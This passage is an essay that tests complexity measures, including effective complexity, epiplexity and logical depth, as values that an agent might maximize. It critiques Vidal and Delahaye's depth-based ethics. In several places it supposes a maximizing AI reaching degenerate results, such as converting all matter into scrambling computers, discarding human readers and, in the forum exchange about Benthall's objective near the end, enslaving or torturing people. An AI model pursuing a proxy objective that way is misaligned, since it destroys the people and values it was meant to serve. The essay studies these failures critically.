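Some of this complexity was an artefact. When cream shades gradually into coffee, one row of the blurred picture always lies on the border between two classes, and tiny fluctuations push its cells to one side or the other, creating speckle that makes the compressed file longer. The researchers therefore used seven classes and moved any cell that was only one class away from the majority in its row into the majority's class. The peak survived in the version with swaps but largely disappeared in the other version. That disappearance agrees with a proof in the paper's appendix. If the particles move independently and the blur is wide enough, the averages almost certainly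 stay close to their expected values, so a short program can calculate the whole blurred picture from the grid size and the number of steps.

There is no proof that the complexity is real in the version with swaps, since a better program might describe the swirls much more briefly than gzip does. Still, the result is good evidence that one natural measure rises and falls as people expect, at least in one simple model.

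It is much less informative about what an agent maximizing the measure would do, because the agent doesn't have to wait for the cream to spread. It could divide the cup into squares somewhat wider than the blur and fill each with coffee or cream by coin toss. Blurring removes fine noise but leaves these squares visible, and their pattern is as random as the tosses. If the side of the cup doubles, the peak complexity reached by natural mixing doubles too, but the number of random squares quadruples, so in a large cup the squares have a much higher apparent complexity. Choosing a different blur only changes how coarse the noise has to be, and Aaronson and his co-authors remark that states with high apparent complexity are easy to produce for any reasonable way of blurring.

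### Which intermediate states win

Giving both extremes a low score fixes the most obvious fault of Kolmogorov complexity, since a string of coin tosses no longer scores highest on most of these measures. But it doesn't determine how to rank everything else. Feldman and Crutchfield point out that many quantities in physics vanish at both very low and very high temperatures. One is magnetic susceptibility, which describes how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field. Nobody thinks that increasing it would make the universe better, so vanishing at both extremes is not enough to make a quantity worth maximizing. Feldman and Crutchfield recommend asking of any new measure exactly what it measures and which question it should help to answer.

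Grassberger argues that there should be no unique measure of complexity and that different definitions are useful in different places. Scientists can use several measures at once, but anyone who wants to maximize complexity has to choose, because maximizing different measures leads to incompatible results. Maximizing statistical complexity would produce enormous counters, maximizing apparent complexity would produce random squares, and maximizing the product of entropy and disequilibrium would produce a lottery between zeros and noise. None of these is what people had in mind when they placed organisms between crystals and gases. To rank organisms highest, defenders of complexity have to say which kind of structure in them is valuable and find a measure of it.

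## Effective complexity: counting only the regularities

In 1996 the physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd defined an object's effective complexity as the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities, excluding its random details. They think this measure comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by complexity.

In *Simplicity and Complexity*, Gell-Mann (2001) illustrates the idea with three neckties. The simplest has stripes in three colours that repeat at regular intervals. Another has a pattern that takes somewhat longer to describe, and a hand-painted tie from Austin, Texas, needs a very long description. These descriptions leave out soup and wine stains, which aren't part of the pattern. By the same standard, a novel with many characters and subplots is complex, and so is the United States tax code.

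To separate the pattern from the stains, Gell-Mann imagines a collection of objects that share the tie's regularities and differ in everything else. A complete description of the tie then has two parts, one that describes the collection and one that picks out this tie from it. Only the first part counts towards effective complexity. Gell-Mann compares it to a computer program, and the second part to the data that a user feeds into the program.

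### The formula

Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) turned this into an exact definition in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*. They imagine a scientist who has a string *x* and wants a theory of the process that produced it. A theory is a probability distribution P over strings. Its complexity K(P) is the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities, and its entropy H(P) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the theory.

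A good theory has to make *x* a typical outcome, which means that the probability of *x* is not much below 2 to the power −H(P). It also has to be economical, so K(P) and H(P) together may exceed K(*x*) by only a small allowance Δ. The effective complexity of *x* is the complexity of the simplest good theory:

EC(*x*) = min { K(P) : *x* is typical of P and K(P) + H(P) ≤ K(*x*) + Δ }.

Sophistication is a closely related measure that goes back to talks by Kolmogorov in the 1970s. Moshe Koppel gave it its name in 1987, and Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow later simplified his definition. One version uses a finite set S instead of a probability distribution. Picking out one member of S takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members, so the formula becomes

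soph(*x*) = min { K(S) : *x* is in S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(*x*) + *c* },

where *c* is again a small allowance. In words, sophistication is the length of the shortest description of a set of which *x* is a typical member. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, report that the two measures agree closely. They can differ by a multiple of the logarithm of the string's length, and the allowance may need a similar adjustment.

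### Three strings

The table applies the set version to three strings of a million bits. The figure of 100 bits is a rough allowance for the lengths and a few fixed instructions.

| String | Set that the formula selects | Bits to describe the set | Bits to pick out the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million zeros | the string alone | about 100 | 0 |
| One million coin tosses | all strings of a million bits | about 100 | 1,000,000 |
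| 1,000 coin tosses, repeated 1,000 times | all strings that repeat some 1,000-bit block 1,000 times | about 100 | 1,000 |

The zeros also belong to the set of all million-bit strings, but picking them out of that set would take a million bits, far more than the formula allows. For the coin tosses, a set containing only the string itself would satisfy the condition, but its description would be a million bits long, and effective complexity is the length of the shortest description that qualifies. Ay and colleagues prove that almost all *n*-bit strings have an effective complexity of at most about log₂ *n*, which is 20 bits for a million tosses. The measure therefore corrects the main fault of Kolmogorov complexity.

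The block in the repeated string can go in either part of the description. The rule can include the block and so specify the whole string, or the rule can be just "repeat a block of 1,000 bits 1,000 times", with the block supplied as data. Both descriptions have nearly the same total length, so the formula selects the one with the shorter rule. The block therefore counts as noise, although it determines every digit of the string.

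### Frozen accidents and the stamped world

Gell-Mann's own account seems to imply a different answer. He values frozen accidents more highly than Bennett does and thinks they produce most of the effective complexity around us. An accident's outcome is random, but it can then produce regularities across large regions of space and time. One of his examples is that living things use right-handed sugars and left-handed amino acids, though the mirror-image molecules would apparently have worked as well. A random block that recurs a thousand times fits this description.

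The formula can accommodate him if someone decides in advance which regularities matter. Ay and colleagues describe a scientist who thinks the value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetic forces, is important and so accepts only theories that predict a value near 1/137. This scientist tends to find a higher effective complexity than colleagues who regard the number as an accident. Similarly, requiring the exact digits of the block raises the string's score to about 1,000 bits, but requiring every digit of a million coin tosses would raise their score to a million bits.

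Measuring an object's source instead of the object itself leads to the same choice. Okamoto (2019), in *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory*, compares 1,000 characters typed by a chimpanzee with 1,000 characters of Shakespeare. He measures the complexity of the probability distribution behind each text by the size of the smallest circuit that can simulate it, which is computable. The chimpanzee's text has low complexity because a small circuit can pick characters at random. For the repeated block, somebody still has to decide whether the source would choose a new block each time or always produce this one, which would require a circuit that contains the block.

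The choice matters a lot for an agent that can copy one arbitrary pattern onto everything. Under the unmodified formula, the resulting world scores about as low as a world of zeros, so the agent gains nothing. On Gell-Mann's reading, the pattern is a frozen accident with the widest possible consequences, so its full length is added to the score.

An agent maximizing effective complexity gains a pattern's length only once, however many copies it makes. The handedness of sugars, for example, recurs in every cell but adds only about one bit to a description of life. The agent would therefore choose the longest pattern it could and make only as many copies as a regularity requires. If two are enough, it would fill the library's disks with two copies of the same coin tosses, as an agent maximizing Bennett's shared information would, and score 2 trillion bits. The library's books might score only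 16 billion bits, because a two-part description of them could consist of a language model of that size and the encoded text, and only the model would count. Requiring patterns to recur at least a thousand times would limit the repeated coin tosses to 4 billion bits, so the books would score higher, but a defender of the measure would have to choose that threshold with the books in mind.

### Strings with the highest scores

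Ay and colleagues prove that strings with high effective complexity exist at every length, even without a list of important features. This was not obvious, since random strings score low. Under the strictest standard of typicality, the effective complexity of some *n*-bit strings falls short of *n* by little more than log₂ *n*.

A proof by Antunes and colleagues gives an example of such a string. Suppose we list all strings of a certain length and run all programs side by side. We mark a string whenever a sufficiently short program prints it. Whenever a short program turns out to work for every piece of data up to a given length, we also mark everything it prints. The limits on length guarantee that some strings are never marked, and the first of these has no economical two-part description with a short program.

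Finding that string would require knowing that no program still running will ever stop and add another mark. Deciding which programs eventually stop is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. Antunes and colleagues cite earlier work showing that strings with nearly maximal sophistication encode the answers to the halting problem for smaller programs. They add that such strings are believed not to appear with high probability in any statistical experiment, though strings that score high on a stricter variant of sophistication sometimes can.

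These scores are also sensitive to small changes in their parameters. For some strings, increasing the allowance *c* by a fixed multiple of log₂ *n* lowers the sophistication from almost *n* to a small multiple of log₂ *n*. Antunes and colleagues conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of *c*, not a single number. Antunes and Fortnow had tried to avoid the problem by building the allowance into the score as a penalty, but small changes in the penalty's weight can still change the result drastically.

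### High effective complexity requires enormous depth

Ay and colleagues also connect effective complexity to logical depth, roughly the running time of a string's near-shortest programs. Let *k* be the string's Kolmogorov complexity and *f* any increasing computable function. Suppose the string's effective complexity exceeds the number of bits needed to describe *k*, plus an amount that depends on *f* and on how much longer than the shortest program a near-shortest one may be. Then every near-shortest program for the string runs for more than *f*(*k*) steps. The theorem requires a technical condition on how two versions of Kolmogorov complexity are related, and most strings meet it.

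The function *f* can be simple and still grow extremely fast. One example is a tower of *k* exponents, each equal to *k*. For *k* = 3, the tower is already 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose some near-shortest program does finish within *f*(*k*) steps. The string then belongs to the set of everything that programs of about *k* bits can print in that time. Describing this set takes little more than describing *k* and *f*. The set has at most about 2*ᵏ* members, so picking out the string takes about *k* more bits. The total is close to the string's Kolmogorov complexity, so the set is a good theory of the string, and the string's effective complexity is small.

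This makes the library's effective complexity awkwardly low. Its Kolmogorov complexity is about 500 billion bits, a number that takes 39 binary digits to write down. If, as Gell-Mann supposes, simple laws and a long series of chance events produced the world, a program could work through every possible history, calculate the probability of each possible library, and use these probabilities to decode a short description of the real one. This would take an enormous number of steps, but far fewer than a tower of 500 billion exponents. Unless the library happens to have some much shorter description, its effective complexity is therefore about 40 bits plus a fixed overhead, close to that of coin tosses filling the same disks.

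The digits of pi also score low, because a simple theory generates them. Gell-Mann accepts a similar result for the energy levels of atomic nuclei. As a student he expected the laws behind the levels to be extremely complex, but physicists now believe that the levels follow from simple theories by calculations too elaborate for the computers of 2001. He therefore says that the levels have very little effective complexity but great logical depth.

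The unmodified formula fails the ranking test because it puts the library and pi near the bottom, with the zeros and the coin tosses, and gives the highest scores to strings that nobody can expect to find. According to Antunes and colleagues, Gell-Mann and Lloyd suggested limiting the running time of the program that describes the regularities. With a suitable limit, the program could no longer describe the library by working through all possible histories, and would have to use features such as grammar and vocabulary.

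### Observers with limited computing power

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) build such a limit into their measure by considering an observer who can only use programs that finish within a given time. They look for the shortest two-part description of the data under this limit. The length of its model is the data's "epiplexity", short for "epistemic complexity", and the unpredictable remainder is the data's time-bounded entropy.

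A short program can add very little to the Kolmogorov complexity of the data it works on, but it can create a great deal of epiplexity. In Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton with a few simple rules on a two-dimensional grid, an observer with unlimited computing power can run the rules. An observer with less power does better to learn which kinds of objects form on the grid and how they move and collide. Finzi and colleagues also mention AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from only the rules and games against itself. The rules and the learning method are short, yet the trained network is large, and it would be odd to say that it had learned almost nothing.

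Epiplexity can therefore give the library a high score without a list of the features that matter. Random access keys and pictures with shuffled pixels score low, and so does the output of a strong pseudo-random generator for an observer who lacks the seed. Pi remains a problem because it also scores low. An observer with enough time to calculate its digits needs only a short program, and one without enough time sees noise.

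Finzi and colleagues can also estimate the measure in practice, whereas nobody can reliably estimate sophistication. They train a neural network on the data and plot its prediction error during training. The area between this curve and the final error roughly estimates how much structure the network has learned. On coin tosses that never repeat, the error stays at one bit per toss, so the area is zero. But if a network memorizes the repeated block after seeing it once, its error is about one bit per digit over the first 1,000 digits and zero after that, so the area is about 1,000 bits. By this estimate the block counts as structure, as it seems to for Gell-Mann, and an agent could get a high score by repeating the longest random block the network can memorize.

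Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity to help choose training data for AI systems, and they warn that it doesn't guarantee that the structure a model extracts will be useful for any particular task. The structure in the repeated block, for example, may have no use at all. Epiplexity also depends on the observer's computing power, so anyone who wanted to maximize it would have to specify which observer's limits to use.

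### A longer rule book

Effective complexity passes the test of definition once the machine, the allowance and any time limit are fixed, but sophistication is unstable, so the choice of allowance can reverse a ranking. Gell-Mann's informal version, in which people decide which regularities matter, gives the best ranking of familiar things. It puts novels above striped ties, and a defender of complexity would most likely adopt it.

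Effective complexity is highest in a world whose rules take as long as possible to describe. Requiring a thousand copies of each pattern protects the library from stamps, but not from a new language. An agent could invent a grammar with hundreds of billions of bits of arbitrary exceptions and fill the disks with sentences that obey it. One sentence can follow many rules at once, so requiring a minimum number of uses limits the number of rules much less than it limits the number of copied patterns. The new books would have far more regularities than the old ones, even if they weren't about anything.

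The same applies to institutions. Every new exemption that applies to enough people lengthens the description of the tax code's regularities, even if it makes all of those people worse off. Gell-Mann's examples of complexity also include Japanese culture, which many people would want to preserve for its own sake. Description length cannot explain why they would feel differently about the tax code.

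## Logical depth and the ethics built on it

Logical depth measures how long a computer takes to produce an object from its description, regardless of the description's length. A grammar with billions of arbitrary exceptions has a very long description but little depth, because a computer can quickly copy out the exceptions and apply them. Bennett, who introduced the measure, describes it as the plausible number of computational steps in an object's causal history. Vidal and Delahaye based their universal ethics on it, so it is the measure with the most developed moral theory.

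### Slow programs and fast ones

Imagine feeding a universal machine with coin tosses instead of a written program. Let P(*x*) be the chance that it prints the string *x* and stops, and let Pₜ(*x*) be the chance that it does so within *t* steps. A particular program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs contribute far more to these chances than long ones. Bennett calls *x* "*t*-deep with *b* bits of confidence" if

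Pₜ(*x*) / P(*x*) < 2⁻ᵇ.

With *b* = 20, this means that when the machine happens to print *x*, the chance that it took *t* steps or fewer is below one in a million. Bennett compares *b* to a significance level in statistics. Nobody can be certain how a string originated, but one can reject the hypothesis that it originated quickly, just as one can reject the hypothesis of a fair coin after enough tails in a row.

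A million zeros are shallow because a short loop prints them in about the time it takes to write them down. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because no program that produces them is much shorter than one that contains the whole sequence and prints it. That program is fast, and because it is nearly as short as possible, it accounts for a large share of the chance that a random program outputs the sequence.

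For the first million binary digits of pi, the print program is as long as it is for the coin tosses, but programs of a few thousand bits can calculate the digits. If the shortest of these has 3,000 bits, the print program is less likely than that one by a factor of about 2 to the power 997,000. Almost every random computation that prints the digits therefore calculates them, and their depth is roughly the time that the calculation takes. Vidal and Delahaye say that this string has a large depth. Bennett says only that digits of pi may be deep, since nobody has ruled out an equally simple program that is much faster. Either way, the depth cannot be enormous, because a textbook formula gives the digits in several billion elementary operations, which a laptop can finish in about a minute.

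Bennett (2018), in *Occam’s Razor, Boltzmann’s Brain and Wigner’s Friend*, also gives a more compact definition. The depth of *x* at significance level *s* is

Dₛ(*x*) = min { T(*p*) : U(*p*) = *x* and |*p*| − |*p\**| < *s* },

where T(*p*) is the running time of the program *p*, and *p\** is the shortest program that prints *p* itself. The condition excludes programs that are themselves compressible by *s* bits or more. It excludes the print program for pi, which contains a million digits that a few thousand bits could replace, and admits the print program for coin tosses.

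Vidal and Delahaye simplify the definition to the running time of the single shortest program. This makes depth fragile, because the shortest program may be extremely slow while another that is one bit longer is fast. Even in the full definition, raising the significance level by one bit lowers the depth of some strings by an amount that grows with their length faster than any computable function. Depth also depends more on the choice of machine than Kolmogorov complexity does, since one machine may need *t*² + 4*t* + 23 steps for a job that takes another *t* steps. Depth is therefore well defined only for a fixed machine and significance level, and even then, like Kolmogorov complexity, it is uncomputable.

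### Rocks, bacteria and a beer-can tab

Depth gives sensible results for most of the eight test objects. A crystal is shallow because a program can quickly expand its short description. A gas at equilibrium is shallow even if it has existed for an extremely long time. A program that retraced its history would have to specify exactly how many steps to run, and Bennett points out that this number would take about as many bits as describing the gas directly. Age alone doesn't make an object deep. Old rocks contain evidence of the time since they solidified, but a computer could quickly simulate their uneventful history.

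Bennett proved that logical depth obeys the slow growth law, with some slack for differences between machines. Under this law, a fast process is very unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. In the bacterial culture, the first cell contains evidence of billions of years of evolution, but its growth into a bottleful of descendants is quick and easy to simulate. The bottle is therefore only slightly deeper than the single cell, as Bennett wanted.

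The theorem applies to turning one object into another, so it allows two shallow strings to be deep together. For example, let *x* be a deep string and *r* a string of coin tosses of the same length, and let *y* be the string made by flipping each digit of *x* wherever *r* has a 1. Both *r* and *y* are almost certainly random and therefore shallow, but together they are deep, since comparing them digit by digit recovers *x*. If *r* and *y* were on separate disks, each disk would look like worthless noise, yet erasing either one would destroy all the depth.

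Depth also lasts for a while after death. Asked about the complexity of a bacterial culture after the bacteria had died, Bennett answered that it would probably still be pretty deep at first and become shallow as the cells decayed into carbon dioxide, water and other simple substances. He lists dead bodies and fossils among the things that people call complex. Vidal and Delahaye argue that killing a person is bad because every human being has a very high depth, but on Bennett's account a well-preserved corpse keeps most of it. They can still condemn the killing because of what the victim would have gone on to learn and create, but then the wrong depends on how much depth the rest of the victim's life would have added.

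Depth ranks human products less satisfactorily. Bennett called the pull-tab of a beer can he had found a "trivial and worthless byproduct of biological evolution", but judged that it probably made the ground under it almost as deep as the civilization that produced the beer, because nothing like it could plausibly exist without such a civilization. Asked to compare the tab with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, he said that the palace was deeper, "but maybe not much". Vidal and Delahaye expect depth to explain why a person might save the last copy of a Nobel laureate's novel rather than the last copy of an airport novel. By Bennett's reasoning, the two books would have almost the same depth, because both are evidence of the same evolution, language and printing industry.

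A defender could count only the depth that an object adds to everything else in the world. The tab would then count for almost nothing, since there is plenty of other evidence that our civilization exists. This works better for novels too, but it would make the value of an object, or a person, depend on what else exists.

### From long work to final value

In *Computation and Civilization* (2013), a talk to supercomputer users, Bennett himself raised the possibility of an ethics based on depth. He wanted a standard of value that did not start from human interests, and suggested that a good deed might be one that builds something hard to replace. He also raised the objection that a nuclear weapon is complex but not good. He answered by considering its consequences, since Hiroshima lost a great deal of complexity within seconds, including private thoughts and social relationships that nobody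 could reconstruct from the rubble. He concluded that an ethics based on mathematics was possible in theory but unlikely to appeal to many people. In a 2024 talk at the Niels Bohr International Academy in Copenhagen, he proposed using algorithmic information to avoid the problem of telling which systems are conscious when asking which have rights.

Vidal and Delahaye develop the idea into a theory. Their argument has four steps:

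1. People generally value complex structures that took long work to produce, such as living beings, books, works of art and scientific theories.
2. These things are valuable because of the long computation behind them, and not because they contain many bits.
3. Logical depth measures that computation.
4. Depth therefore has final value wherever it occurs, including in animals, machines and lifeless objects.

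Even if what people value is a good guide to what is valuable, the second step needs more support than the examples give it. Books also inform and move their readers, and many living beings have feelings. Most of the examples have such features as well as a long history, so they cannot show which feature matters. The best evidence offered is people's special concern for endangered species and last copies, which depth explains neatly. But people worry much more about the last copy of a book they think worth reading than about the last copy of an old telephone directory.

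Minimalist art poses a problem for the third step. A plain white canvas has little depth, so Vidal and Delahaye suggest that its computational content may lie in new relations between the work and the world. But the discarded beer-can tab also has a deep relation to the world, so this reply doesn't give the canvas more value than the tab.

They derive three imperatives from their conclusion. The first is to preserve organized complexity, by which they mean depth. This can mean preserving function as well as structure, so losing vacuum-tube computers is no great loss while other computers can perform the same operations. The second is to augment it by creating new deep things. The third is to promote "recursively" whatever preserves and augments it. A mathematician who proves a theorem creates depth directly. Writing a book about the theorem helps it survive, founding a library helps the book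 survive, and supporting a government that collects taxes for libraries helps the library survive.

The imperatives to preserve, augment and promote organized complexity can conflict. Vidal and Delahaye discuss whether their theory requires protecting a murderer, since a murderer is a deep object, and answer that preserving may sometimes matter less than augmenting or promoting. They also say that a utilitarian theory could use the growth of organized complexity as its utility function, which would make the imperatives three ways of increasing a single total. Without such a total, someone has to weigh the imperatives against each other, and depth is no longer a maximand.

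### Five ways to add it up

A total requires a rule for combining the depths of different things. Vidal and Delahaye imagine dividing the universe into components, such as people, countries or galaxies, and list five possible goals. The scores below are for three components with depths of 10, 10 and 2, where the first two are copies of each other.

| Goal | What it maximizes | Score | An easy way to raise it |
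|---|---|---|---|
| Global | the depth of all components taken together | between 10 and 12 | run a new, long computation |
| Additive | the sum of the depths | 22 | copy the deepest component |
| Egalitarian | the lowest depth | 2 | deepen the shallowest component |
| Elitist | the highest depth | 10 | put all resources into the deepest component |
| Nashian | the product of the depths | 200 | deepen the shallowest component first |

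Vidal and Delahaye do not choose between these goals. They say that each has arguments in its favour and that theories based on happiness face the same choice. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the problem is unique to depth, but their theory still lacks the definite ranking of whole worlds that a maximand must supply.

The additive goal has a special problem. The order of two sums of depths can depend on the machine, since running times on different machines can differ by a polynomial. For example, two components with depths of 10 and 10 have a higher sum than two with depths of 15 and 1 (20 against 16). On a machine that squares every running time, the sums are 200 and 226, which reverses the order. Copying also raises the sum very quickly, so the additive total does not obey the slow growth law that made depth attractive to Bennett.

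### How much a second life counts

With the global goal, copies add almost nothing. This is right for a library but harder to accept for people, because if two people lived identical lives, the second life would add almost no value, however happy it was. Bennett mentions this as a problem, since we would like to believe that the happiness of many people is not like many copies of a good book. He answers that people's experiences are so different that they scarcely overlap. When a listener asked whether the same applied to every tree in a forest, Bennett replied that individuality of experience fades somewhere between humans and bacteria.

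This answer makes the value of a life depend on how unusual it is. A medieval peasant who lived much as the neighbours did would count for less than an eccentric. Even a completely different life may add no depth, depending on whether depth is measured on a serial or a parallel machine. A serial machine does one operation at a time, so it has to simulate two simultaneous lives one after the other, and the second adds its own running time. A parallel machine can simulate both at once. Bennett notes in his earlier talk that a civilization's plausible byproducts take no extra time on a parallel machine. By the same reasoning, a second life of the same length adds nothing to the global depth, even if it has nothing in common with the first. Whether eight billion lives count for much more than one would then depend on a technical choice with no obvious connection to ethics.

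The additive goal avoids this by counting every person separately, but it also counts every copy of a file separately. Zenil criticizes the global version in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches* (2018). He says a new child can increase the world's depth, but two people do not automatically have twice the depth of one, and a larger population may exhaust the resources that future complexity needs. He concludes that the theory gives no clear answer on whether somebody should have children. It also gives little guidance on giving to charity or torturing an animal, and killing a neighbour "may or may not" increase depth.

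Depth also varies between people. Vidal and Delahaye admit that a strict application of their theory would at first sight value a genius above an average person. They reject this result because we generally assume that all human lives have equal value, and because equal rights seem most compatible with democracy and hence with social efficiency. The first reason doesn't come from the theory. The second fits the theory, but it makes equality a means to depth, which people should give up if another arrangement produced more depth.

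Vidal and Delahaye accept a similar consequence for politics. If somebody established that totalitarian societies were better at preserving complexity and at steering the creation of new complexity, "then they should be preferred". Vidal and Delahaye think the opposite is true, because democracies seem much more favourable to diversity, art, science and human flourishing. They may well be right about human societies so far, but an agent that maximizes depth doesn't have to choose between two kinds of human society. As Zenil points out, under the theory humans matter only as long as nothing else produces depth more efficiently.

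### The deepest world

Because of the slow growth law, an agent must compute for a long time to reach a high score. Filling disks with coin tosses would not work. Bennett estimates that a system with *N* two-valued parts can go through at most about 2ᴺ steps before it returns to an earlier state, so its greatest possible depth is of that order. For 300 parts, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, more than any physical computer could perform. A few thousand bits of memory are therefore enough to hold an extremely deep string, and time and energy would mostly limit the agent.

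One suitable design starts with a string of a million zeros, scrambles it by a fixed rule, and keeps scrambling the result by the same rule for as long as possible, storing only the latest string. If the rule has no shortcut, any short program that produces the final string has to go through all the rounds. A computer that does a billion rounds per second would complete about 3 × 10¹⁶ in a year. Nobody has proved that rules without shortcuts exist, but Bennett reports that many experts believe there are pseudorandom generators strong enough to allow outputs of exponential depth.

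If depth is defined serially, the agent would convert all available matter into such computers, start each from a different short seed, and store all the final strings. If depth is defined in parallel terms, only the longest chain of steps counts, so the agent would build the fastest and most durable single computer possible and use everything else as fuel or spare parts.

The stored strings would look like coin tosses. Vidal and Delahaye write that one can see depth either as the quantity of structures in an object or as the quantity of computation in it. In this world, the strings contain an enormous amount of computation but no structure that anybody could notice or use. People who chose the measure to explain the value of symphonies and living beings would hardly want this result, so the maximum is degenerate by their own standards. Zenil reaches a similar conclusion with a different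 argument. He argues that if what matters is the same for people as for machines, the theory would imply that humanity should devote all its resources to calculating depth.

Logical depth gives more reason to preserve the library than Kolmogorov complexity does. The books took a long history to produce, so on the serial definition an agent would have a reason to keep one compressed copy of each. The imperative to preserve would also protect them. But neither the serial definition nor the imperative gives the agent a reason to keep readers, unless readers add depth faster than computers made from the same matter.

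### The Bitcoin blockchain

The blockchain, a public file that lists payments in the digital currency Bitcoin, is an existing record much like these scrambled strings. Computers called miners compete to add each new block of payments. They combine the block's data with a guess and scramble both with a function called SHA-256, and the first to get a result below a set threshold adds the block. No known method is much better than trying one guess after another, but anybody can check a winning guess almost immediately.

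Vidal and Delahaye say the blockchain has great logical depth, and the definition supports them. Suppose one guess in 2⁷⁰ succeeds. A program can quickly copy out the winning guesses, or it can leave out about 70 bits of each and recover them by repeating the search. For a thousand blocks, the second program is about 70,000 bits shorter. By Bennett's standard, the quick program is therefore far less plausible, and the blockchain's depth is roughly the work the miners did, as long as SHA-256 has no shortcut.

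Vidal and Delahaye argue that the case links depth with intrinsic value because depth makes the file nearly impossible to falsify in practice. But protection against forgery is an instrumental benefit, like that of the library security system, which they value only for the books it protects. Bitcoin's rules adjust the threshold so that a new block appears about every ten minutes. If miners double the number of machines, the threshold becomes harder to meet and each new block gets twice the depth, while the number of payments in it stays the same. Forgery becomes harder, which is useful up to a point, but it would be odd to say that the list of payments had become twice as valuable for its own sake. Ethereum, another large digital currency, stopped using this kind of mining in 2022. Its new blocks contain far less computation but do the same job.

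Zenil uses Bitcoin as an example of waste, since mining raises the depth of the world "without any evident benefit" and uses up natural resources. A defender of the theory might answer that the electricity could have produced something deeper or better. But "better" requires a standard other than depth, and a concert or a scientific experiment probably would not produce more unavoidable computation per unit of electricity than chips designed solely for that purpose. An agent that maximizes depth would probably prefer the chips. If somebody found a shortcut through SHA-256, the blockchain would turn out to have been fairly shallow all along, and the theory would imply that it never had much value.

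### Cost and value

The blockchain fits an objection that the computer scientist Nick Szabo made in *Measuring Complexity* (1994), before Bitcoin existed. Szabo argues that depth often goes together with value, but that it objectively measures cost. He compares a cow with a California condor, an endangered vulture. The two are about equally deep, but the last condor would cost much more to replace than the billionth cow, whose genes exist in all the others. Yet the cow is far more useful to somebody who needs a meal or a jacket. Szabo thinks that calling something valuable because it is expensive repeats the mistake of Marx's labour theory of value, which holds that a product's value comes from the labour needed to make it.

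Logical depth closely parallels Marx's labour theory of value. Marx counted only socially necessary labour, so a coat is not worth more because a slow worker made it. Depth similarly measures only the computation that no shortcut can avoid. But Marx also held that labour spent on a useless thing creates no value. Depth has no such condition, so a long, pointless calculation still counts in full.

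Vidal and Delahaye could reply that Szabo's cow shows only that depth differs from usefulness. They claim that depth has final value, and they point out that market prices differ from ethical value in every moral theory. They could add that the difficulty of replacing a thing is a reason to protect it. In a fire, a museum should rescue an irreplaceable manuscript before a reprint. This is the best reply, and it explains much of their theory's appeal, because depth does help to decide what to save first.

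Depth is a guide to value only among things that somebody already has a reason to want. The work needed to replace the manuscript matters because we would want to replace it, whereas nobody needs to repeat a pointless calculation when its output is lost. Szabo explains that deep things are often worth having because a part that evolution or a designer has perfected for one purpose is more likely than a random part to be useful for another. On this account, depth is a good sign of value for genomes and tools but not for the scrambled strings.

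Vidal and Delahaye say that keeping large tables of prime numbers made sense in the nineteenth century, but that people can now delete them because computers regenerate them quickly. The depth of the tables has not changed, because a program's length and running time do not depend on whether anybody has discovered it or built a machine to run it. Only the time and effort people need to regenerate the tables have fallen, which suggests that Vidal and Delahaye sometimes have this time and effort in mind rather than depth.

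### Depth relative to human history

A maximizer of depth has no need for humans, so one possible repair is to count only depth that builds on what humans have done. Benthall suggested this in 2014 in *Proposal*, a post on an online forum about the dangers of powerful AI. He imagined a machine that could achieve any objective perfectly and looked for one that would not end human history. Let *u* be a description of the universe at some future time and *h* a description of humanity when the machine starts, including human DNA, psychology and institutions. D(*u*) is the depth of the universe, and D(*u*/*h*) is its depth for a computer that receives *h* for free. Benthall's original objective was to maximize

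D(*u*/*h*) / D(*u*).

This ratio tends to favor computation that does not depend on human history, which is nearly the opposite of what he expected. He thought it would penalize such computation so severely that the machine might become hostile to extraterrestrial life. Suppose that humanity has a depth of 100 and that two possible futures each have a depth of 1,000. The first has nothing to do with humans, so knowing *h* saves no time and the ratio is 1,000/1,000, or 1. The second continues human history, so knowing *h* saves 100 steps and the ratio is 0.9, and the machine would therefore choose the first.

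Benthall realized during the discussion that he had made a mistake, and said so several times. One intermediate version added D(*h*) to the numerator, which gives 1.1 and 1.0 for the same two futures and so keeps the wrong order. He then suggested maximizing

D(*u*) − D(*u*/*h*)

instead, and he developed this version in a later post. It gives 0 to the future without humans and 100 to the one that continues human history, as he intended.

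Most of the counterexamples in *Proposal* came from a commenter called Manfred. He asked why the machine should let a human brain go on thinking when it could overwrite it with a program that solves logic puzzles, or make the brain's neurons encode the running times of other programs. He also imagined humans enslaved as parts of a giant computer. Benthall answered that such worlds would have a high D(*u*), which his formula penalized, and that their depth would owe little to humanity in particular. He contrasted the giant computer with a "Montessori World" in which everybody makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition. Manfred saw no reason why the depth of the two worlds should differ as Benthall wanted, since the slaves look simple only if one ignores what their bodies and brains are doing in detail.

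Manfred's most precise objection uses the same trick as Bennett's pair of random-looking strings. A spy can combine a deep message with a secret string of random digits, so that anybody without the digits sees only noise. Descriptions of humanity contain plenty of random detail, which the machine could use as the secret string. It could then produce a universe that looks random, and therefore shallow, to a computer without *h* but is very deep for one that has *h*. D(*u*/*h*) would be much larger than D(*u*), and the original ratio, which Benthall had thought must stay below 1, could rise far above it. Benthall replied that humanity is deep, unlike a string of random digits, but agreed that something was seriously wrong with his formulas. The trick would not help a machine that maximized the difference, because it would make the difference negative.

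Another commenter asked whether the objective could rank a world where somebody stubs a toe below one where nobody does. If people produced the most depth when pain made them think frantically, the commenter added, the machine would create many people and torture them. Benthall answered that he was trying to prevent extinction, not to create a utopia.

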